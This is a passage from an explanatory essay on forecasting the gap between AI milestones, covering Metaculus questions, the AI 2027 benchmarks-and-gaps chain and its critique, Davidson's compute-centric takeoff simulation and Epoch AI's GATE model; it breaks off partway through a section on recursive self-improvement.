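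That gives a third meaning of the gap, which can differ from the gap among worlds that actually finish. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, the usual calculation for the imaginary world assumes that patients who drop out had the same chances as those who remain, which often isn't true. For example, if governments were most likely to stop the fastest takeoffs, the observed gaps would be longer than the technically feasible ones, even if forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

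In casens's Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 12.1% probability to a gap of more than fifty years, which could mean sixty years or never. The median is the same either way, but nobody can calculate a mean from the answers.

### Getting the gap directly

The simplest solution is to ask for the gap directly, which can give a very different answer from subtracting the median dates. In October 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for a more demanding general AI, 38 months apart. Superintelligence should take at least as long to arrive as general AI, yet the median forecast for the gap from weak AGI to superintelligence was only 28.1 months. Disagreement between forecasters probably explains some of the discrepancy, since about 1,800 people answered the weak AGI date question and 357 answered the gap question. The milestones also have separate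 definitions. But a discrepancy like this would be unsurprising even if one person had answered every question.

Subtracting medians would also exaggerate how much opinion has changed. In October 2025 the two median dates on the page for Anthony's question were 68 months apart, and that difference fell by 44% in a year. The direct forecast of the gap fell by only 14%, from 32.8 months to 28.1.

A good question also asks separately whether the second milestone will arrive and how long it will take. It could ask for the probability that TED-AI ever follows AC and then, assuming it does, the number of months by which there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it has arrived. A single number for the gap doesn't show how the forecaster treated cases where TED-AI never comes. Davidson's own guesses in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* do part of this. He gives about a 50% chance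 that the climb from 20% to 100% of tasks takes less than three years, and states that this assumes human-level AI by 2100.

Forecasters who use a simulation can calculate the gap within each run. The program draws one set of assumptions, calculates both dates and records the gap between them. After thousands of runs, the forecaster takes the median of the recorded gaps. This preserves any connection between the dates, because both come from the same assumptions. In the model behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, some assumptions increase how much AI speeds up research both before and after full coding automation. Separate forecasts of the two dates wouldn't show that connection.

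Adjustments by hand should also keep each run's pair of dates together. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Halstead thought the model allowed too many slow takeoffs because it ignored AI's help with hardware. He gave each run a maximum gap between AC and TED-AI, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and moved TED-AI earlier wherever the gap exceeded it. He also set a minimum gap of six months with a 25% probability, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out. He then reweighted the runs so that the AC dates matched his own forecast, which left each run's adjusted gap unchanged.

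Capping the gap at five years in the five-world example would move the second milestone from 2037 to 2034 in world B and from 2055 to 2050 in world E. The median second date would fall from 2035 to 2034, but the median gap would still be one year.

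## How do errors grow when several gaps are chained?

A forecaster can make a chained forecast of a long gap by dividing it into stages, estimating each stage and adding the results. The forecast's reliability depends on whether the errors in the stages tend to cancel out or to fall in the same direction.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

AI 2027 relied partly on a forecast of this kind. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, such as writing code to train a model, on which METR has compared AIs with human experts. They treated RE-Bench as saturated once an AI averaged 1.5 points on five of its seven tasks, about what they thought the best human would score with eight hours per task.

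A curve fitted to past high scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then chose their ranges by judgement. Lifland's 80% range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench may still be far from replacing a company's programmers, because the benchmark's tasks are short and self-contained, and the AI can check its score as it works. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between such an AI and an SC. Each milestone keeps the requirements of the one before and adds a new difficulty, so they can only arrive in order. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the gaps. The table gives medians in months, with 80% ranges in brackets.

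| What the AI must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding projects that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague instructions, with no tests to check the work | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
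| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Working cheaply and fast enough to be an SC | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Medians added together** | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so they still need converting to calendar time. A simulation draws a size for each of the seven gaps, adds them up, and then works through the total, raising the pace as AI gives researchers more help. Lifland's median guess was that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The simulation also slows the growth of computing power from 2029 and subtracts a few months because companies have better models internally than they release. The resulting median date for SC was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032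 for FutureSearch.

The first gap accounts for much of the uncertainty. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it alone would exceed 144 months, more than three times the sum of his seven medians.

### Five gaps of about a year

Suppose a simpler chain has five gaps, each with a median of 1 year and an 80% range of 0.25 to 4 years. Each gap follows a lognormal distribution, so it is as likely to be more than four times its median as less than a quarter of it. The medians add up to five years, but the total depends on how the errors are related.

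| Relation between the five errors | Median total | 80% range | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.4 years | 3.8 to 16 | 9.0 |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 5.7 years | 1.7 to 19 | 9.0 |
| All gaps run fast or slow together | 5 years | 1.25 to 20 | 9.0 |

Readers can check the first row with a short simulation that draws five gaps at random, adds them, repeats both steps many thousands of times and sorts the totals.

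If five gaps each have a median of one year and their errors are independent, the median total is well above five years, because a gap can overrun by much more than it can fall short. Each gap can be at most a year shorter than its median, but it has a 10% chance of exceeding four years, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 41%. If all the gaps run fast or slow together, the median total is five years, because when one gap is at its median, the others are too.

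Shared errors also widen the range. Independent errors partly cancel, so the top of the 80% range for the total is about four times the bottom, compared with sixteen times for a single gap. When the gaps move together, the range for the total is also sixteenfold. A forecaster who assumes independence when the errors are shared will overestimate the typical wait and be too confident in that estimate. In the example, they would think the chance of finishing within two years is tiny, when it is about one in five.

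Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 because they thought the difficulties of the various skills were probably related. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland said that much of his uncertainty, both before and after coding automation, is about how much ability a given amount of computing power and research will produce. If it produces less than expected, many stages will take longer, so the forecasts for those stages will be wrong in the same direction.

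In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the writer Steve Newman described the forecast as a pile of intuitive guesses, mostly in series, and concluded that the final result deserves much less confidence than any single step. As the example shows, a sum of independent gaps does have a wider range in years than one gap, but its percentage error is smaller. Newman's conclusion is stronger when the guesses share a cause, or when the chain only makes sense if every guess about its structure is right. Newman also added the table's medians to get 30 to 75 months, but acknowledged in a footnote that this was probably not valid.

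### Missing and overlapping stages

No correlation setting can correct for a stage the forecaster forgot. Newman listed work that a simple picture of AI research leaves out, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. If any of these proves hard to automate, it could delay everything that depends on it. The "anything else" row in the table allows for such surprises, but its size is a guess. FutureSearch's median for it was nearly three times Lifland's.

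People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. Listing a project's steps may help because people tend to leave some out when they plan it all at once. According to *Backward planning*, a psychology paper on predicting completion times, tests of this remedy have had mixed results. Kruger and Evans found that it reduced the bias. Forsyth and Burt (2008), in *Allocating time to future tasks*, found that adding up estimates for the parts reduced underestimation when people were likely to underestimate the whole task, but made estimates too long when people were likely to judge the whole task about right.

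Splitting therefore seems to lengthen estimates, which improves them only if they were too short. It isn't clear that AI forecasts are too short. Newman invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. An AI 2027 forecaster agreed that their method resembled planning and probably needed some correction. But in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman also quotes one of the forecasters as saying that their median for general AI was about 2060 three years earlier, and about 2031 by 2025. Adding time for the planning fallacy would have made the earlier forecast look even worse. The experiments on splitting also concern people predicting ordinary tasks, so they are only weak evidence about new research.

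Adding up stages that overlap makes a forecast too long, the opposite of the error caused by missing stages. If two skills each take a year to develop but AI companies work on both at once, the wait may be one year instead of two. Defining each milestone as "the same as before, plus one more difficulty" prevents double counting only if the forecaster estimates just the extra time. Lifland tried to do this for the gap involving vague instructions. He estimated how long the whole skill would take to develop, then supposed that 50% to 90% of it would already have come from learning to do very large coding projects. This cut his estimate to between a tenth and a half of the original. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed overlap, which is as hard to estimate as the stages themselves.

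### One assumption in several stages

Seven gap estimates that look separate can rely on the same judgement. For the first gap, Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They estimated how quickly the horizon was doubling and how many more doublings an AI would need. Lifland then used a similar doubling time to estimate the gap for very large codebases. If doublings take twice as long as he expected, both estimates will be too short.

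In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized this part of the forecast. One complaint was that Lifland's estimate for large codebases was inconsistent with the possibility, allowed elsewhere in the forecast, that doublings would speed up. Lifland and colleagues conceded in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that "this might be true".

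The larger dispute was over the speeding up itself. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last, even without AI helping with research. If the first doubling takes *T* months, an endless series of doublings then takes

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With Lifland and Jurkovic's median of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. As titotal pointed out, the formula does not include the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

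Lifland and colleagues accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. They argue that the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They defend the accelerating trend for two reasons. First, an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. Second, the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long project to another. By December 2025 they thought they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%, although they agreed that the recent data were only weak evidence for it.

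The reply about the starting horizon is reasonable, but it doesn't show that acceleration is 10%, a rate the original forecast treated as certain. At a 5% rate, the same sum gives 90 months instead of 45. Lifland added uncertainty about the rate in May 2025, which moved the median date for SC only about a month later in each of the forecast's two methods. Those medians combine many possible trends, some with no acceleration, so they may not show how much a single run depends on the rate.

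### A speed-up that multiplies through the chain

An error in one gap lengthens or shortens the forecast by some months, but an error in the speed-up from AI's help affects all the remaining time, because the simulation divides the remaining work by the pace of progress.

The AI 2027 code contained an error of this kind. Suppose AI currently multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by 1.1 and an SC will multiply it by 8.5. Lifland meant to interpolate between the extra speed at each end, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add back the original 1. Halfway through the work, this gives

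1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code interpolated between 1.1 and 8.5 themselves, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms and half to computing power, which this multiplier doesn't speed up. The code therefore put overall progress at the halfway point at about 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.43, which is roughly 40% too fast.

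When titotal extended the model's speed-up into the past, it fell below 1, as if earlier AI tools had made researchers slower than having no AI at all. Lifland and colleagues confirmed the bug, paid titotal $500, and calculated that fixing it made the median date for SC about nine months later. The corrected model also matched past time horizons better when they assumed accelerating growth, but they attribute much of that fit to luck because they had not run the test before publication.

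A second mistake was conceptual. The AI Futures Project later explained that the forecasters had assumed, without realising it, that software improvements would not get harder to find. In their model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast from then on.

Assumptions about how much work each step needs matter more towards the end of a chain. Suppose researchers have done ten years' worth of work and AI then doubles their pace. If each further step needs another ten years' worth, each takes five years. But if each step requires doubling the total work done, the next three steps need 10, 20 and 40 years' worth, and take 5, 10 and 20 years. The third step then takes four times as long as it would under the first assumption, even though the first step takes the same time under both.

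Lifland changed the model in May 2025 so that each doubling of total research effort brought the same amount of progress. This made the median date for SC eight months later in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. Together with smaller changes that a reader named Peter Johnson suggested or inspired, it moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030.

Lifland also found that he had estimated the cost-and-speed gap by reasoning about price and speed, when the SC standard concerns the number of copies and their speed. His original median was 6.9 months. Redoing the calculation gave about 0.7 years from RE-Bench results and 1.9 years from wider data on AI prices. The correction would lengthen this one stage by up to a little over a year, which is similar in size to the effect of the speed-up bug. An error in a multiplier is harder to notice than an error in a single gap, because no single row of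 the table looks wrong, but it isn't always the larger of the two.

### Does the forecast bet against Amdahl's law?

Newman doubted that AI could speed up research as much as the forecast assumed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

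times faster. Speeding up 90% of the work by a factor of 100 makes the whole job only about nine times faster, and no speed-up of that 90% can ever make it more than ten times faster. AI 2027's forecast for the years after SC assumes speed-ups that eventually reach 2,000. Under Amdahl's law, this is possible only if less than 0.05% of the work stays at its old pace.

AI 2027's supplement had anticipated the objection, arguing that progress depends on the quality of experiments as well as on how fast researchers carry them out. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, an AI that chooses much better experiments could more than double progress. Newman replied that AI research includes many different activities, and that doing one of them better won't always make up for slowness in another.

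The discussion that followed was mainly about what "superhuman AI researcher" means. Newman had taken it to mean an AI that does the job of someone with the title "AI researcher". Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter who did not co-write AI 2027, explained that the milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill, because AI must be able to do every activity that would otherwise hold research back. Comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland supported this reading. In the follow-up post, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe.

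The broad definition answers the objection, but it lengthens the gap before the milestone, which must now include the time AI takes to remove every bottleneck. Newman accordingly said that the early milestones might take longer than he had assumed. A forecaster who uses the broad definition to justify a large speed-up after the milestone, but a narrower one to estimate the gap before it, would make both gaps in the chain too short.

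### A chain or a single estimate?

AI 2027 allows a rough comparison, because Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method, which extends the trend in time horizons until AI can handle tasks long enough for an SC, then adds time for cost and speed. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in real companies would probably be good enough. To account for the ways METR's tasks are easier than real work, he raised the requirement on those tasks to ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. This estimate combines most of the gaps in the chain into one number.

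| Lifland's median date for SC | April 2025 | After the May 2025 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Extending one trend | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | – |

The chain gave a later date both times, as the psychological research on splitting tasks might suggest. Fixing the speed-up bug as well moved the simpler method's median to November 2029 and lowered its probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. In April, Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for problems outside both models, was already 2030. He later wrote that 2030 looked more right than the chain's December 2028. The corrections support him so far, but SC has not arrived, so they show only that mistakes in the early models made their dates earlier.

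Lifland originally gave the chain more weight because it made the gaps explicit. The model that replaced it in December 2025 doesn't start from RE-Bench and no longer splits the remaining distance into parts, although users can add one combined gap. titotal had argued that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and Lifland and colleagues "basically agree", attributing its inclusion partly to a lack of time. With median settings, the new model put SC in December 2031, five years later than the simpler of the old methods did under similar assumptions about accelerating growth. About two of those years came from assuming that AI helps research less before SC. This correction therefore mattered more than any one of the small gaps in the original table.

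titotal's broader advice was that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theory or evidence behind them. Lifland and colleagues replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a good defence of building a model, but it doesn't show that a model with more stages is better than one with fewer.

Chaining gaps is worth doing when the stages draw on different evidence, such as price data for one and coding tests for another, because their errors are then more likely to cancel. A chain also shows where people disagree. FutureSearch expected a somewhat shorter first gap than Lifland did, but its estimate of how long AI would take to learn to work from vague instructions was three times Lifland's. That disagreement is much more useful to investigate than the difference between a forecast of 2032 and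 one of 2028. If the stages finish one at a time, forecasters can replace estimates with observations as they go.

A single estimate is better when the estimates for all the stages would rest on the same hunch, or when nobody can say where one stage ends and the next begins. It is also better when there are comparable finished projects, since their total times include unplanned delays. *Backward planning* notes that such comparisons are relatively rare even for ordinary tasks, and nobody has yet built a superhuman coder. For SC, it is probably best to make both estimates and, if they differ by years, look for a missing stage, a double-counted stage or a bad multiplier before averaging them.

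## How does a compute-based simulation turn computing power into years?

A forecaster can treat the gap as a single distance, rather than a series of stages, and estimate how fast AI developers will cover it. Davidson's 2023 simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, does this for the gap between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. It measures the distance in effective compute, and the speed as the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the biggest single computation anyone uses to create an AI.

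### Dividing distance by speed

If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, Davidson's best-guess distance of four orders takes four years. But growth should speed up along the way if AI helps with the research. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace rises steadily with progress, from one order of magnitude a year at the start to four at the end. After x orders of magnitude the pace is 1 + 0.75x, so the whole distance takes

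∫₀⁴ dx / (1 + 0.75x) = ln(4) / 0.75 ≈ 1.85 years.

The first order of magnitude takes about nine months, and the fourth takes a little over three months. Averaging the starting and final pace would give 2.5 orders of magnitude a year and a gap of 1.6 years, which is too short because developers spend more of the time at the slower pace.

The distance matters as much as the pace. If the pace still quadruples from start to finish, covering one order of magnitude takes less than six months, and covering eight takes 3.7 years.

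### How far is it from 20% to 100%?

Davidson starts with the later milestone, AI that can do every cognitive task. His best guess is that training it would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020, more than 300 billion times as many as the largest training run he had for comparison. The figure builds on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated training requirements by comparison with the human brain. If the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks is four orders of magnitude lower, it is 10³² operations.

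The distance itself rests on several weak kinds of evidence, which Davidson sets out in the Open Philanthropy report.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Distance in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Successive language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cover the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger might cover it | About 2 |
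| Length of tasks | The hardest tasks may need training on problems that take a month, instead of ten seconds | More than 5 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Firms must reorganise work around a partial replacement, so AI good enough for that may be nearly good enough for the whole job | Smaller |

The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a summary for general readers, puts the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them at one to nine orders of magnitude of compute, with the highest probability around four. Davidson's own range is slightly narrower, at one to eight. The blog's upper limit is nine because about twelve orders of magnitude separated the AI of the time from AI able to do everything, and AI that could do 20% of tasks seemed at least three away.

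Davidson points out that the brain evidence has a weakness because it treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. A limited system might therefore automate 20% of tasks long before anyone could build one that does them all.

### What sets the pace

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson assumes that spending grows faster after "wake-up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors and governments see how much it could be worth. The table splits spending into two parts.

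| Factor | Assumption after wake-up | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Total research spending to date grows about 25% a year, and each doubling of it brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency | About 2.2 years |
| Operations per dollar | Yearly hardware research spending grows about 17% a year, and each doubling of total spending to date brings about five doublings | About 3 years at first, then shorter |
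| World spending on AI computation | Grows as in earlier semiconductor booms and wartime munitions production | About 3 years |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | Triples every year until it reaches a cap | Under 8 months |

With human effort alone, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth slows to about 0.4 once developers can't put a larger share of the world's chips into one run. The average is about 0.5, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. The full simulation includes further delays and gives twelve years.

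AI's help then shortens the gap. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and matches what people produced on each. People can concentrate on the other half, and total output doubles. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do much more of the automated work than people did, but this helps only to the extent that extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Economists describe that with a substitution parameter, ρ, which is negative when tasks hold each other back. With unlimited AI labour, output rises by a factor of

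(1 / (1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of the tasks then multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. Under Amdahl's law, only the lower figure in each case would be possible, because extra work on the automated tasks adds nothing to output.

The same formula applies to research, and a simplified version shows how much AI's help shortens the gap. Suppose the distance left is proportional to the share of tasks that people still do, and the pace is one divided by that share. Going from 80% to zero takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units with it, so the gap becomes 2.5 times shorter. In Davidson's simulation, AI's help cuts the gap from twelve years to about five, which is almost the same ratio.

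The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Multiply software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Look up the share of tasks that AI trained with that much could do, and check that there is enough computing power to run the copies needed.
3. Calculate how much the economy produces and how much hardware and software research gets done.
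4. Use those results to update the three quantities, and move on to the next period.

The gap is the time from when the share passes 20% to when it reaches 100%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the mathematics of the third step, which has separate formulas for goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. Each formula combines human labour, AI and equipment.

### From one simulation to a set of probabilities

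The five-year gap comes from a single run with Davidson's preferred settings. The median over 10,000 runs with varied settings is about three years. Part of the difference comes from redrawing impossible combinations of settings. If full automation took little compute and the distance between the milestones were long, AI would already have been doing a noticeable share of the economy's work in 2023, and it wasn't. Redrawing those cases lowered the median distance from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median gap to about four years. The rest of the difference comes from runs in which AI research is easier to automate than other work.

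Davidson then adjusted the results by hand. The middle column below shows values interpolated between the quantiles he published, and both columns are conditional on full automation by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | About 15% | About 25% |
| Less than 3 years | About 50% | About 50% |
| Less than 10 years | About 85% | About 80% |

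Davidson gave short takeoffs another ten percentage points of probability because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the simulation cannot represent. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer in general, to allow for slow deployment and for work such as gathering data. These changes roughly cancel at three years, so the median stays the same even though his forecast differs considerably from the simulation's.

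Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation behind Davidson's guess that going from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to superintelligence would take less than a year. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling is 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, so that it takes 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power used to train the AI could then run about 100 million copies. If they could all work in parallel, they would supply those researcher-years in about two weeks. Davidson estimates that the doubling would take about a month.

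One quick doubling isn't superintelligence, and later ones could be slower if the returns to research effort are poor. Davidson also lists expensive experiments and training runs lasting months as possible obstacles. His guess assumes that people don't deliberately slow down.

### Which inputs matter most?

Davidson varied each input in turn between a cautious and an aggressive value. The computation needed for full automation affected the length of takeoff most, partly because a lower requirement leaves less room for a long gap. The distance from 20% to 100% automation came second. The next three inputs, in order, were how much faster research goes when effort doubles, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The strength of the bottlenecks ranked sixth.

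The two most important inputs are also among the least certain. Davidson fitted the hardware and software returns to historical data, although he describes the software data as massively uncertain. He had no such data for the distance between two kinds of AI that nobody had built. He also based the effect of limited equipment on what he calls a "wild guess" that unlimited AI with no extra machinery would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold.

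Astral Codex Ten counts sixteen main inputs and about fifty others, and raises the suspicion that forecasters adjust numbers like these, perhaps without noticing, until the date matches current opinion. According to the blog, this is less of a concern for the takeoff estimate, because there was no settled opinion for it to match. That slightly favours the gap forecast, but doesn't show whether three years is right. The blog also found that changing the inputs easily moves the date, but only unusually pessimistic settings remove the burst of very fast progress near full automation.

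### Letting investment respond

Davidson assumes how fast spending grows before and after wake-up. *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculates that growth instead. It models the whole economy, using an imaginary planner who divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner looks ahead and chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

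Money for AI can buy chips or pay for research into hardware and software. According to Epoch AI's documentation, software efficiency S grows at the rate

θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is research investment and θ fits the formula to current growth. The exponent φ makes progress harder as software improves, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Growth also slows as software nears an assumed limit. Buying chips gets more expensive the faster the planner tries to do it, and heat puts a ceiling on the world's total computation.

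The planner splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it. Training automates no tasks until the effective compute used for it passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

GATE therefore produces a path for the economy, whereas Davidson's headline result is a number of years. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that with the default settings, the world economy could be growing by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. At that rate output doubles in less than four years, so GATE's results are more relevant to Christiano's economic test of takeoff than to Bostrom's. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50% to 70% of tasks. Most of the acceleration happens over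 roughly a decade.

The planner's foresight also produces some strange results. Wages worldwide total about $50 trillion a year, and an investor who knew that AI would eventually do all that work would spend heavily to make it happen sooner. GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. The default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

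Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results less extreme with three optional additions. The first reduces research investment because firms don't capture all the benefits, the second makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third stops workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. They conclude that bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had expected. But even with the first two additions, the investment figures were so unrealistic that the model is probably missing something important about how people invest. They say they can't identify the main cause.

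GATE is less useful for studying what follows full automation. It includes only tasks that people do now, so further training has no use once AI can do them all. Software also can't improve explosively in GATE unless the economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. Davidson's model can produce a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence because it allows software to improve rapidly while the economy changes less. Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers.

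### What happened to the date and the gap

Computing power and software both improved faster than Davidson assumed. His original settings put full automation in about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating them with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median settings give 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gets a similar date for automating AI research alone, using only eight inputs.

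The update also shortens the gap, but by much less. By 2024, developers were increasing the computation in the largest training runs four- to fivefold a year, and software efficiency was roughly tripling each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings. At the new rate, four orders of magnitude take 3.7 years even without help from AI, less than half of Davidson's eight years.

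Putting the new growth rates into the simulation moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. A second change lowers the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², based on the judgement that AI in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together, the two changes move full automation to late 2028 and the 20% mark from about 2036 to 2026. The gap shrinks by only one or two years, from about four years to between two and three, even though full automation comes more than a decade earlier.

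That is still a large proportional change, since the gap shrinks by between a quarter and a half. It probably didn't shrink further because Davidson had already assumed that spending would accelerate after wake-up, so the old pace during the gap was well above 2.5-fold a year. The new estimate of the gap is only as reliable as the 2.5% figure and the unchanged distance of four orders of magnitude. Nobody can confirm that the share of tasks AI could readily automate passed 20% in 2026, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

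### Brains, jumps and factories

Davidson's starting point, a comparison with the human brain, now looks dated. In its own model, the AI Futures Project replaced it with the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, arguing that by 2025 this was better evidence of how much computation is needed. The group still thinks brain comparisons have done surprisingly well. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both used them to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Someone who rejects the comparison can put a different estimate of the computation needed into Davidson's model and keep everything else, but would then need to check the distance against the new figure.

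A more basic objection is that a new method could make AI much better all at once, while the model assumes that AI's abilities rise smoothly with effective compute. Astral Codex Ten associates this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of sudden takeoffs. Davidson estimates about a 6% chance of a jump near human level that exceeds ten years of earlier progress. He also argues that takeoff could be very fast without such a jump, because progress can be both smooth and steep.

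Davidson's code sets the shape of the smooth curve with a rule that few readers of the headline figure would know about. It places the 5% mark below the 20% mark by a fixed fraction, about 36%, of the distance from 20% to 100%. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% alone. The distance grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the 5% mark drops by about one order of magnitude. Oddly, raising the estimate for the hardest tasks has made the easiest ones easier to automate, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. Rewriting the code so that the early marks stay put lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to 11.

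AI also needs data and training environments, which Davidson's model leaves out. The gap could lengthen if data is scarce or shorten if a cheap new source becomes available. *GATE* (2025) acknowledges a similar omission and adds that a single measure of software efficiency doesn't capture how some improvements work better at one scale of computation than another.

Physical limits could also slow AI progress. Astral Codex Ten compares a superintelligent designer to someone who brings the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome, where building it would first take centuries of work on coal, steel, plastics and microchips. Likewise, chips need complicated factories, and a long training run takes months however clever the staff are. Davidson replies that better software needs no new factories, and that his bottleneck settings already limit how much AI labour can achieve without more equipment.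 This is a reasonable answer to the objection for the gap between two levels of AI ability, as long as there is enough computing power for experiments.

A compute-based simulation is less convincing for the wider economy. GATE assumes that software alone can replace people at every task, including those that would need robots, which makes its growth figures too high. Davidson's simulation also has no delay between developing an AI and using it. He treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate question. If AI is aligned, he expects it to take about ten years to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%, compared with about three years to become able to do them.

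## How quickly could AI research accelerate once AI does all of it?

Davidson's guess that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a year depends on what happens after the first quick doubling of software efficiency. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if AI researchers run short of something else they need.

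### The feedback law

Most models of this process use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

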